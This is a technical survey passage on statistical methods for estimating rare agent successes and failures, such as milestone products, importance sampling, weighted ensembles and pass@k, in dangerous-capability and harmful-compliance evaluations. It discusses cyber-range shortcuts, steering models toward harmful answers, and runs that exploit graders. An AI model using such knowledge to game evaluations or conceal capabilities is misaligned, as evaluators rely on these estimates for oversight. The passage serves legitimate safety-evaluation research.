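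Reusing successes makes the stage estimates depend on one another. In subset simulation, this adds a bias inversely proportional to the number of samples, which *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) describes as negligible compared with the random scatter. With agents, the scatter is the bigger problem. At a 30% success rate, 25 runs of the first stage leave only seven or eight states to start the second from, so about three runs share each state. If some states are much better than others, runs that share a state tend to succeed or fail together, and the figure of 61% is too optimistic.

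The same paper notes that subset simulation assumes the intermediate events come to resemble the final one. A milestone can violate this assumption if most runs pass it in a way that keeps them from finishing the task. Suppose the agent can finish the task from only one in fifty of the states saved after a milestone. An evaluator who has saved eight states will probably have none of these, and will conclude that the next stage is impossible.

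### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with the results of complete runs on ten short tasks, such as debugging a script, analysing a spreadsheet and following clues through a series of folders. They say the tasks come mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, but their task list marks only four as adapted from it. Each task had two to eight milestones. The agents used GPT-4o on six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 on four, so the success rates don't show how well current models would do, but the test of the method is still useful.

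For each task, the researchers made 100 complete runs and 100 runs of every stage. The agent had to submit an intermediate answer at each milestone. Every later stage started from a randomly chosen success at the previous stage, with the full text of that run and whatever remained of its 30 messages. Starting each stage with a fresh allowance would have estimated p for a larger message budget than the complete runs had.

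The researchers graded the complete runs in two ways. One enforced the order of the milestones, so a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at each one in turn. The other, outcome grading, was based only on the final answer.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of 97.5% interval | Complete runs, order enforced | Complete runs, outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
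| Debugging program | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

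With the order enforced, the estimates were close, and only the interval for "Agent script" excluded the result of the complete runs. This is weak evidence against the method, because it rests on a single success. If p had been 0.3%, the upper end of the interval, the chance of at least one success in 100 runs would have been 26%.

Under outcome grading, seven of the ten intervals lay entirely below the observed success rate. Two of these misses, on "Marathon pace" and "Collatz sequence", were small and could be due to chance, since the observed rates, each from 100 complete runs, also have a standard error of about four percentage points. The other five were too large for chance to explain. On "Scavenger hunt", for example, the agent found the answer in 79% of complete runs, twice the milestone estimate.

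Success was rare only for "Agent script", so the experiment mostly tested the method in cases where an evaluator wouldn't need it. It used these cases because checking an estimate of 0.1% with any precision would take tens of thousands of complete runs.

### Successes that bypass a milestone

The main cause of the low estimates is that an agent can succeed without passing every milestone in order. The product of the stage rates covers only the expected route, so

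p = probability of success by the expected route + probability of success by any other route

On "Scavenger hunt", 33 of the 79 correct final answers came from runs that had not submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, as did 33 of the 91 on "Freon volume". More stage runs would have made the estimates more precise but no closer to p.

An agent can depart from the expected steps in several ways. It may do them in another order, such as by fixing the bugs in a large program as it finds them. It may guess an intermediate answer, or not need it. In one calculation, an agent worked in marathons per hour, while the milestone was a speed in kilometres per hour. Sometimes an agent does everything expected but fails to submit the intermediate result, so the grader doesn't recognise the milestone.

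An agent may also fail a stage and recover later. *Imaging-101* (2026) tests coding agents on problems in scientific imaging, and scores how well they plan and write individual program modules separately from complete runs. Claude Opus 4.6 failed both separate tests on 22 tasks, yet it solved three of those tasks end to end after checking and revising its work. It solved 17 of 57 tasks in all, and it had failed at least one of the separate tests on 12 of those 17. Some of those failures may have been bad luck that did not recur. But an evaluator who treated a correct plan and correct modules as necessary milestones would have predicted failure on all 12.

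Estimates of rare successes are especially prone to this error. If the expected route succeeds 0.1% of the time and an unexpected shortcut works 1% of the time, the milestone method underestimates p by a factor of eleven. The misconfigured router on AISI's Zero Energy network created such a shortcut. An evaluator who had used breaking into the outer machines as a milestone would have measured the difficulty of a step that the agents could skip.

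The evaluator can reduce the error by keeping only the milestones that every successful run must reach. If an agent can complete two steps in either order, the evaluator can combine them into one stage. This makes the estimate less precise, because longer stages have lower success rates, but an imprecise estimate of p is more useful than a precise estimate of the probability of one route. Setting up a digital wallet fits the method well, because an agent must install the software before creating a wallet, and create the wallet before generating an address.

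### Starting from someone else's work

Even when there is only one route, the estimate can be wrong because the prepared states are better or worse than the agent's own. Suppose an agent passes the first milestone with clean work in 10% of runs and with messy work in another 20%. It then passes the second milestone from 50% of the clean states but 5% of the messy ones, so p is 10% × 50% + 20% × 5% = 6%. An evaluator who starts the second stage from a clean human-written solution will estimate 30% × 50% = 15%.

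Something similar happened on the task "Agent script". Only seven of the 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions. When the researchers reran the second stage from a human-written solution, the estimated success rate for the whole task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. The success rate was 1% in complete runs where the agent had to complete the stages in order. A human-written start can also make an estimate too low, for instance if the agent has trouble understanding code it would not have written itself.

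Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, measured the effect of prepared states on a larger scale. They collected 100 chains of related bugs, nearly all of them three bugs long, from public Python projects. In one condition, the agent started each bug from code containing the official repairs for the earlier bugs. In another, it started from code containing its own earlier repairs. The success rate per bug, averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the agent's history, was 58.9% with the official repairs and 36.5% with the agent's own. For GPT-5.5, the rates on the first, second and third bugs were 61%, 70% and 76% with the official repairs, but 63%, 41% and 28% with its own.

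These figures make the milestone method look worse than it is, because the agents carried on after a failed repair and so started many of the later bugs from code that still contained an earlier one. To estimate the probability of repairing a whole chain, an evaluator only needs the success rate on each bug after the earlier repairs have succeeded. Agents solved every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from official code, and in 17.0% when they built on their own work. Multiplying the stage rates within each chain would give the first figure on average, so the milestone method would have overestimated success by about 18%. For a rare success, that error is small compared with the random scatter.

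The gap may be larger elsewhere. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), agents extend a codebase through a series of milestones, each of which becomes available once its prerequisites are complete. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents scored about 80% or more when every milestone started from reference code, but at most 38% when they worked continuously. As with the success rates per bug, these scores don't show how far a product of stage rates would be from the true success rate. Many milestones don't depend on one another, and an agent that fails one can still earn credit for others.

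#### Checking the product

Peng and colleagues propose comparing the product of the stage rates with the success rate of complete runs. In their example, an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time when tested separately, which predicts that it will complete all four in 41% of runs. If it completes all four in only 10%, something about working continuously makes the task harder. They define the horizon residual as the logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the observed rate, which here is ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41. For the chains of bugs, it is only ln(20/17) = 0.16.

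This check needs complete successes, which the evaluator lacks on a very hard task, so it is practical mainly on easier tasks of the same kind. The evaluator then has to assume that the ratio carries over to the hard task. If the product of the stage success rates differs from the success rate of complete runs, the cause could be the agent's own mistakes, a long history that distracts it, or routes that bypass the milestones. Jin and colleagues could partly separate these causes. Letting the agent keep its conversation history from earlier bugs hardly changed the average success rate per bug (36.9% with the history, 36.5% without), so the damage came mostly from the code.

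A prepared state may also not match the agent's earlier work. For example, an agent may pass the first milestone with a valid database design that differs from the reference solution, while the second stage starts from the reference design. The second stage's success rate is then measured from a state that the agent's own work would not have produced. Starting later stages from states saved during the agent's runs avoids this problem.

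Multiplying stage success rates that have been averaged over many tasks can give an estimate that is too low or too high. Suppose that half the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate on each of two stages, and half are hard, with 10% on each. The agent completes 41% of tasks on average, but multiplying the average stage rates gives 50% × 50% = 25%. For GPT-5.5 on the chains of bugs, multiplying the average rates from official code gives 33%, but it solved every bug in only 24% of chains. This estimate is too high, probably because the researchers kept only chains in which another model had solved more than half of the bugs, which left many chains with a single hard bug. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying the stage rates within each task before averaging over tasks.

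In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) show how to recreate an agent's states exactly. They compared two versions of an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. One was trained on demonstrations, and the other was trained further by reinforcement learning. They replayed each version's recorded actions up to the point where two correct actions would complete the task, checked that the simulation matched the recording, and let both versions continue from there. An agent's success rate is the share of its runs that reach such a point, multiplied by the share of those points from which it completes the task.

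The version with reinforcement learning reached such points about six times as often as the other. Liu and Qian warn against comparing agents only on the states each one reaches, because a weak agent may reach late states mainly on easy tasks. An evaluator who tests a weaker agent's later stages by starting it from states a stronger agent reached faces the same problem, since the weaker agent might have reached those stages in a worse position or not at all.

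*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses a task where prepared states cause no such trouble. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves disks between pegs, and because the prompt fixes the strategy, there is exactly one correct position before every move. The researchers could therefore estimate the success rate per move from a random sample of moves, without playing the whole game, but few tasks that matter to evaluators are this constrained.

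### What failures at every stage can rule out

If every run of some stage fails, the product of the stages' success rates is zero. Phuong and colleagues dealt with this by having an expert help the agent choose its actions and measuring how much help it needed. Evaluators can also calculate an upper limit, just as they would for a single task with no successes.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) does this for results that Phuong and colleagues had published. On a task called "Implement paper", two early Gemini models had each attempted four milestones ten times, and each model had failed all 40 of its stage runs. Forty failed complete runs would limit p to 8.8% with 97.5% confidence, but 40 failed stage runs give a far lower limit if success requires passing all four milestones.

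The probability that all 40 stage runs fail is (1 − q₁)¹⁰ × (1 − q₂)¹⁰ × (1 − q₃)¹⁰ × (1 − q₄)¹⁰. The upper limit on p is the largest product of the four success rates for which this probability is at least 2.5%. The product is largest when all four rates are equal, so (1 − q)⁴⁰ = 0.025 and q is again 8.8%. The limit on p is therefore 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. This is roughly 1,500 times lower than the limit from complete runs, and the whole improvement comes from the assumption about the milestones.

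#### What a failed attempt erases

A limit on one complete run doesn't determine how likely the agent is to succeed if it keeps trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a campaign of B attempts, each at a single milestone. The agent's chance of completing all k milestones depends on how much progress it loses when an attempt fails.

Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. It can then succeed only with k passes in a row, and such a streak can end at B − k + 1 different points in the campaign. Adding up the probabilities of these possibilities gives

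risk ≤ (B − k + 1) × q₁ × q₂ × … × q_k

If the agent keeps all its progress, a failure costs only one attempt. The k passes can then fall anywhere among the B attempts, which allows many more combinations:

risk ≤ B!/(k!(B − k)!) × q₁ × q₂ × … × q_k

For the published record, the full-reset bound shows that the risk stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof that calculates the risk more exactly raises this limit to 185. If progress is kept, the limit is only 10 attempts by the exact calculation and 9 by the simple bound. The next table shows how these limits change with the number of failed runs at each of the four milestones.

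| Failed runs per milestone | Attempts with risk ≤ 1%, full reset (simple bound) | Attempts with risk ≤ 1%, progress kept (exact) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of failed runs multiplies the full-reset limit by roughly 11 to 15, but at most doubles the other limit. Choosing the wrong rule can be a serious mistake. If the agent keeps its progress and passes each milestone 8.8% of the time, which the ten failures at each don't rule out, it has a more than 99.9% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts.

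Many real situations are closer to the second rule. A new run on a fresh copy of the environment starts from nothing, but within one long run an agent can usually retry a difficult step without losing its files or access. For example, an attacker who has broken into one machine may keep control of it while trying to reach the next. A single run with a large token budget might have room for ten more attempts of the size used in the test.

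With saved checkpoints, the results fall in between. If the agent keeps its progress after the second milestone but otherwise starts over, the same record gives a bound of 20 attempts.

Adding milestones makes the certificate look much stronger. With ten failures at each of four milestones, the full-reset bound covers 169 attempts. With ten failures at each of six, it covers 222,455, although the number of stage runs rises only from 40 to 60. If an agent can skip two of the six milestones, the certificate isn't justified for most of those attempts. The evaluator also has to choose the milestones and the number of runs in advance, and this certificate no longer applies if even one stage run succeeds.

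#### Where to put the runs

An evaluator who expects only failures should divide the runs differently from one who is estimating p. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove an allocation rule for cases in which the permitted risk is very small. It treats the milestones between two checkpoints as one segment. Some segments remain unlikely to be completed within the campaign, while the agent is nearly certain to complete others if it tries often enough. The most efficient test divides its runs equally among the milestones of the unlikely segments and spends almost nothing on the rest. (A segment between the two extremes gets a reduced share.)

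Suppose a task has a segment of three milestones followed by a segment of one. In a long campaign, the agent will probably pass the single milestone eventually, even if its success rate per attempt is low. We learn little about the final risk from failures there, so nearly all runs should go to the other three. If the agent keeps all its progress, each milestone is its own segment and all of them need equal testing.

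To bound the risk at 0.01% over a million attempts at four milestones, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failed stage runs under full reset, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress between attempts.

#### The assumption the failures can't test

All these limits assume that, whatever has happened earlier in a real campaign, an agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher than it was from the prepared state. They also assume that the agent can't bypass a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the failed runs don't test this.

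Multiplying success rates can give the wrong answer even when the rates match on average. Suppose a task has two milestones, and that in 10% of campaigns the agent finds a password that makes every attempt succeed, while in the other 90% every attempt fails. If separate tests of the two milestones each start a new campaign, the agent passes each test 10% of the time. Multiplying the rates gives 1%, but the agent completes the task in 10% of campaigns. An agent that learns from its failures can also break the assumption, because its tenth attempt may be better than any the evaluator tested.

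An evaluator can look for such differences by comparing stage runs that start from prepared states with stage runs that start from states the agent reached by itself. On "Implement paper", neither model passed the first milestone, so there were no states of the second kind to compare.

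## Steering runs toward success and correcting the estimate

The milestone method works only if the evaluator knows which states every successful run must pass through. An evaluator who doesn't know them can make complete runs succeed more often, for example by giving the agent a hint, and then correct the estimate to account for the help. Another option is to leave the agent unchanged and copy its most promising runs partway through. Researchers in physics and engineering have used both ideas for decades. Except for one method in which an expert guides the agent, tests on language models have used short pieces of text rather than agents that use tools.

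### Importance sampling

Suppose an agent finds the right approach to a task in 2% of its runs and succeeds in half of those, so its success probability is 1%. A hint raises the share of runs that take the right approach to 50% and changes nothing else, so about 25 of 100 hinted runs succeed. Because the hint made success 25 times as likely, the evaluator gives each success a weight of 2%/50% = 0.04. The estimate is then 25 × 0.04/100 = 1%, which matches the success probability without the hint.

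Statisticians call this importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability that the ordinary agent produces a particular run x, and q(x) is the probability that the steered agent produces it, then with n steered runs

estimate = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all successful runs

The estimate is right on average if the steered agent has some chance of producing every successful run the ordinary agent could produce. In the example, 100 hinted runs give a relative standard error of 17%. Direct sampling would need 3,300 runs to match that.

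Now suppose the task has another solution. The ordinary agent tries it in a further 2% of runs and again succeeds half the time, so the true success probability is 2%. The hint draws the agent away from this solution, and the steered agent tries it only once in 10,000 runs. Each success with this solution therefore has a weight of 2%/0.01% = 200. In 99.5% of evaluations with 100 steered runs, the agent never succeeds this way, and the estimate is about 1%, half the true value. In the other 0.5%, a single success adds 200/100 to the estimate, and the evaluator reports a success probability of about 200%. The average over many evaluations is still 2%.

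Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If the steered agent succeeds with probability r, then

(relative standard error)² = (1 − r + D)/(nr)

D is zero if the steering makes every successful run more likely by the same factor, and it grows as the factors become more unequal. D is zero with one solution and about 1,250 with two. With two solutions, the relative standard error is about 700%, ten times that of direct sampling with the same number of runs.

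The evaluator would probably not notice. The 25 or so observed successes all have the same weight, so a check on the spread of the weights finds nothing wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that such checks can give good results even when the steered model misses a whole class of successes.

### An expert who picks the next action

Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N when an agent failed even at single milestones. The method resembles importance sampling with a person steering. At each step the model proposes N possible actions, and the evaluator sorts them by the probability the model gives them. An expert picks the first that seems likely to make progress. Picking the action at rank i contributes a factor of 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The product of these factors over the whole run is the estimate of p.

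The penalty for each step depends only on the rank of the action the expert picks, not on how likely the agent was to make progress unaided. If the expert picks the first action ten times in a row, the estimate is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, even if nearly every action would have worked. The correct weight for such steps is close to 1. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding a trivial step to a task, such as printing "hello world", halves the estimate and leaves p almost unchanged. With enough trivial steps, an easy task gets the same total penalty as a hard one, so no formula can convert total penalties into success probabilities.

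They tested the method on the ten short tasks from their milestone experiment, with 16 proposed actions per step and three expert-guided runs per task. Every estimate was lower than the share of complete runs that reached the right final answer. On the easiest task, which only required the agent to keep doubling a number, the agent succeeded in 96% of runs, but the estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight first choices give. On the hardest task, it succeeded in 3% of runs and the estimate was 0.8%, so the method ranked the hardest task above the easiest. Across all ten tasks, the rank correlation between the estimates and the observed rates was only about 0.07. The averages left out guided runs that failed, which can only have raised the estimates.

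The weights would be better if the expert marked every acceptable action among the 16, picked one of them at random, and used the acceptable share, such as 12/16, as the weight for that step. The product of the weights would then be right on average for successes that use only actions the expert accepts. It would still miss successes that begin with an action the expert thinks is a mistake. The expert would also have to read 16 proposals at every step of a run that may have hundreds of steps.

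### Choosing where a run starts

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, tried importance sampling on agents before language-model agents existed. It studied two agents trained by trial and error. One drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks, and the other kept a simulated humanoid body standing. The rare event was a failure, either a collision for the car or a fall for the humanoid. The humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes and was trained for fewer than 300,000.

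The researchers chose the starting conditions (the shape of the track or the initial pose of the body) and didn't interfere with the agents' actions. They used a neural network to predict which starts would lead to failure. The finished agent had produced almost no failures to train the network on, so they used records of earlier versions of the agent, which had failed more often.

To estimate the failure rate, they drew starts at random and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. A start with four times the predicted risk was twice as likely to be tested. They weighted each failure by the inverse of that probability. The square root gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right, because the same start can end differently from one episode to the next. Wrong predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as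 long as every start that can fail has some chance of being selected.

| Agent | Goal | Random starts | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Find one failure | 1,000 episodes | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Driving | Estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | Estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

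The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The goal for estimating the failure rate was to get within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. Estimation gains less because it has to account for every kind of failure, whereas a search only has to find one kind.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in much the same situations as the final one. To estimate rare successes, the evaluator would instead need an agent that succeeds more often than the tested agent but in similar situations. A stronger model could work when the tested agent is weak, but none exists when the evaluator is testing the best model available. In that case, the same model with hints might work. The method also needs a range of starting conditions, such as many simulated networks with different software, so it can't help with a single task that always starts from the same state.

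### Steering a language model

Correcting for steering is easier with language models because they assign a probability to every token they write. The evaluator can run the same text through the ordinary and the steered model and calculate the text's exact weight from the two probabilities.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often models comply with harmful requests. It tests five openly available models on 313 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but when it was sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

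To make such answers more common, they added a fixed vector to the model's activations. They calculated this vector from the difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they blended the steered model's token probabilities with those of the ordinary model. They could also steer only the beginning of an answer and let the ordinary model write the rest. These later tokens have the same probability under both models, so they don't affect the weight.

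The estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the reference value for each harmful request came from 10,000 direct samples, which contain only one harmful answer on average at that probability. The match is therefore much better evidence that the estimates are accurate for the more common events than for the rarest.

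Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. In their main test, the event was a given token appearing anywhere in an output of up to 50 tokens from GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method needed on average over 800 times less computing than direct sampling, even counting the computing used to train the copy. Individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, about 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value.

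Yang and colleagues chose this event because they could check their estimate. The model assigns a probability to the token at every position, so even texts that don't contain it help to measure how likely it is. These probabilities also guided training long before the token first appeared. An agent's success rarely provides such a signal. For an agent that might gain elevated permissions and delete data, Yang and colleagues suggest training the copy to issue delete commands more often and using a separate test to determine whether the full event occurred. They have not tried this on an agent.

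The length of agent runs is a bigger obstacle. The weight of a run is the product of p/q over every token the model writes. Tool replies cancel out because the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model took it. Suppose the two models' probabilities differ by about 1% at each token, up or down at random. The weights then typically vary by only about 7% over 50 tokens, but by a factor of about 20,000 over a million tokens, so a handful of runs determine the estimate. Steering only the first few decisions would avoid this, but only helps if those decisions largely determine whether the run succeeds.

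### Weighted ensemble sampling

Weighted ensemble sampling avoids long products of probabilities because it never changes the model. Huber and Kim introduced it in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. Højmark and colleagues suggested it for agents in 2024, and Liu, Didier and colleagues applied it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026).

With 100 runs, it works as follows:

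1. Start every run with a weight of 1%.
2. Let all the runs continue to a checkpoint, then pause them and sort them into groups by how promising they look. Suppose 10 look promising and 90 look ordinary.
3. Divide the places for the next stage equally between the groups, so that each gets 50. Fill each group's places by drawing from its runs at random, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Most of the promising runs are copied several times, and many ordinary ones drop out.
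4. Share each group's total weight equally among its new members. The 50 promising runs share 10%, or 0.2% each. The 50 ordinary runs share 90%, or 1.8% each.
5. Repeat at every checkpoint. At the end, add up the weights of the successful runs.

If five promising runs and no ordinary ones succeed, the estimate is 5 × 0.2% = 1%. Estimates made this way are right on average, however the evaluator forms the groups. Suppose a group has total weight W and m new places. A run in it with weight w gets mw/W copies on average, each with weight W/m. The copies' total weight is therefore w on average, so the redistribution doesn't favour any run.

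Keeping ordinary runs in the ensemble with their full share of the weight also removes the main weakness of the milestone method, because a success that bypasses the expected route still counts.

The precision depends on how well the groups separate likely successes from likely failures. Suppose each promising run has a 10% chance of success and the ordinary ones have none. Direct sampling would then need about 3.5 times as many runs as the ensemble for the same precision. If the signs of promise are meaningless and every run has a 1% chance, direct sampling would need only 0.6 times as many. About half of the ensemble's successes then come from the ordinary group, and each of these counts nine times as much as a success from the promising group.

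Both cases occurred in an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who used TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often an automatic classifier would rate a story as toxic. For one opening, they estimated the probability at 1.24 in 100,000 from about a million direct samples. The ensemble used 14,336 samples per estimate, and the researchers repeated each version with 40 random seeds. The table's figures for direct sampling and the efficiency of the steered model come from the same formula that reproduces the paper's other values.

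| Method | Standard deviation of estimates (per 100,000) | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, grouped by the model's activations, later by toxicity score | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Direct sampling | 2.9 | 1 |
| Steered model, as in Angell and colleagues | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Ensemble, grouped by toxicity score throughout | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Ensemble, random groups | 7.0 | 0.2 |

The toxicity score was a poor guide early on, when a story might contain only a few harmless words. The model's internal activations apparently held some information about where the story was heading. Even so, the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and its estimates varied by more than the probability itself. Its clearest advantage was that only about 3% of its estimates were zero, compared with an expected 84% for direct sampling with the same number of samples. The reference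 value was estimated from about 13 toxic stories and has a relative standard error of 28%, so differences of 1% or 4% between it and the paper's average estimates mean little.

Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate and five repeats. For a disinformation request with a probability of 2.6%, the ensemble's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, no better than the 0.50 expected from direct sampling. For a request about illegal goods with a probability of 0.25%, the ensemble's standard deviation was 0.07 points, compared with 0.16 for direct sampling. Five repeats are too few to be sure that this improvement is real.

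An ensemble also lets the evaluator change the grader after sampling. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event about seven times as common, the same activation-based samples gave estimates within about 1% to 2% of the reference. The samples from steered models gave estimates about 60% too low, because the steering had concentrated on the original event. Being able to change the grader could be useful for agents, since evaluators often discover grading mistakes after the runs are over.

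### Rewriting a run, and splitting a single prediction

Transition path sampling starts from one complete output and repeatedly changes it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied it to TinyStories-8M, an even smaller story model, with texts of 100 tokens. Each step cuts the current text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favours higher scores. The researchers gradually strengthened this preference, then used its known mathematical form to work back to the unmodified model's probabilities.

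The events Dorman and colleagues studied were unusual values of two scores, the text's reading difficulty and its probability under the model. With about 400 million tokens for each method, path sampling measured probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could reach. In the far tails, however, doubling the number of steps changed some estimates by nearly their full size, so they consider those accurate only to the order of magnitude. They had no independent values to check the estimates against. When Yang and colleagues tried path sampling on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

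Many of the stories scored as very hard to read were nonsense, such as a name followed by dozens of repetitions of "ru". The readability formula counts letters per word, so a long string of repeated syllables gets a high score. An agent evaluation that steers runs toward a high score could likewise collect runs that exploit the grader.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, to a problem even further from an agent's task. It estimates the probability that a random input makes a particular token the top prediction of a model with one to four layers. These probabilities range from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. The method repeats subset simulation's cycle of selection and small random changes on the activations just before the model's output, rather than on texts. It starts with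 2,000 sets of activations from random inputs and scores each by how far the target token is behind the leading token. Each round keeps the best 40%, so an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

The method runs about 65,000 inputs through the whole model, then works only on the final layer. Computing the reference values took 4.3 billion inputs. For the rarest tokens, methods that searched for input texts often returned zero, while this one usually gave estimates of roughly the right size. Some of its estimates were far too low, though, because the random changes follow a simplified model of how activations are distributed. The method can also reach activations that no real text would produce. A competing method that tended to overestimate did better when the scoring penalised underestimates more heavily, as a safety evaluator might. The reference values are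 also uncertain for probabilities around one in a billion, because they rest on about four occurrences.

### What today's agents allow

These methods require different things from the evaluator. The table leaves out splitting in activation space because that method applies to a single prediction and has no obvious counterpart for a whole run.

| Method | Restart from the middle of a run | Token probabilities | Guide to success |
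|---|---|---|---|
| Steered model | No | Yes, from both models | Examples or a training signal |
| Expert best-of-N | No | Yes, to rank the actions | The expert's judgement |
| Learned predictor of good starts | No | No | Records of similar agents |
| Weighted ensemble | Yes | No | A way to group unfinished runs |
| Transition path sampling | Yes | No | A score that rises gradually |

Restarting an agent's run from the middle requires restoring its environment as well as its text, because the agent has changed files, started programs and perhaps logged in to other machines. For a task on one virtual computer, the evaluator can save a snapshot and start several copies from it. A simulated network needs a snapshot of every machine at the same moment, including open connections. The evaluator cannot take a snapshot of a live website or of a person the agent is corresponding with. Another option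 is to replay the agent's earlier actions, as Liu and Qian did in their household simulation, but this works only if the environment responds the same way each time.

Obtaining token probabilities is a problem mainly for outside evaluators. Steering a model's activations or retraining a copy requires access to its weights, which the developers of most leading models don't provide. Adding a hint to the prompt is simpler, but the correction still requires the probability that the agent would write the same text without the hint. If the agent writes that it will follow the hint, that probability is practically zero, so the run's importance weight is too.

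Path sampling needs no token probabilities, so Dorman and colleagues argue that it suits models available only through a provider's interface. But it needs too many tokens for long agent tasks. Dorman and colleagues used 400 million tokens to generate millions of short texts, and the same number would cover only eight runs at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens each. The weighted ensemble is more realistic because it can work with a hundred runs and a few checkpoints.

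Some agent tasks have a usable measure of progress. On "The Last Ones", the evaluator could group runs by how many of the 32 steps they have completed. On a software repair, however, the number of passing tests may be a poor indicator of whether the agent has understood the bug. The perfect score would be the run's current chance of eventual success, but Yang and colleagues note that at the start of a run this is the probability the evaluator is trying to find. A weighted ensemble needs only a rougher score, which the predictors that recognise failing runs might supply. But they would have to tell runs of the same task apart, which many can't do well.

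Some successful runs show no early sign of success. An agent may look lost for 40 million tokens and then try the one command that works. No grouping can rank such runs above the others, and copying the runs that look better only makes the estimate less precise. Uesato and colleagues suggest a safeguard for their own method that would also work here. They run direct sampling alongside the method and use the direct estimate if direct sampling produces at least several successes, which at most doubles the computation.

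## Predicting many runs from a few

An evaluator who has run each task ten times may want to predict the results of a hundred runs, since attackers and large companies can afford more runs than most tests include. The formula for pass@k requires p, but the evaluator has only a few successes and failures, on tasks of very different difficulty. These results are enough to estimate pass@k when k is at most the number of runs per task. For larger k, the prediction depends on an assumption about the hardest tasks.

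### Estimating pass@k directly

One can estimate pass@k by putting the observed success rate into the formula. If two of ten runs succeed, the estimate is 20% for p and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% for pass@5. Such estimates are too low on average, and the bias is severe when p is small and k is large. Suppose p is 1% and the evaluator makes five runs. All five fail 95% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero for pass@100. The other 5% of the time, the estimate is close to 100%. The average estimate is therefore about 5%, while the true value is 63%.

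In 2021 Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published an estimator without this bias, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains. With s successes in n runs,

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With two successes in ten runs, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 78%. Any five of the ten runs are a fair sample of five independent runs, so averaging over all the choices introduces no bias. For a benchmark, the evaluator averages the estimates over the tasks.

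The estimator needs at least k runs of each task, because it works by choosing k of the n runs. With fewer than k runs, every estimator based on the number of successes is biased for some tasks. The probability of each possible number of successes in n runs is a polynomial in the success rate p of degree at most n, so the expected value of any such estimator is too. The true pass@k is a polynomial of degree k, so the two can't be equal for every value of p when k is larger than n.

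Even when k equals n, the estimate for one task is crude, because it is 100% if any run succeeded and 0% otherwise. It becomes useful only as an average over many tasks. *Beyond Pass@k* also warns against misusing the formula by setting n to the number of test cases for a single program, since n should count separate attempts to write the program.

### Why the hardest tasks decide the curve

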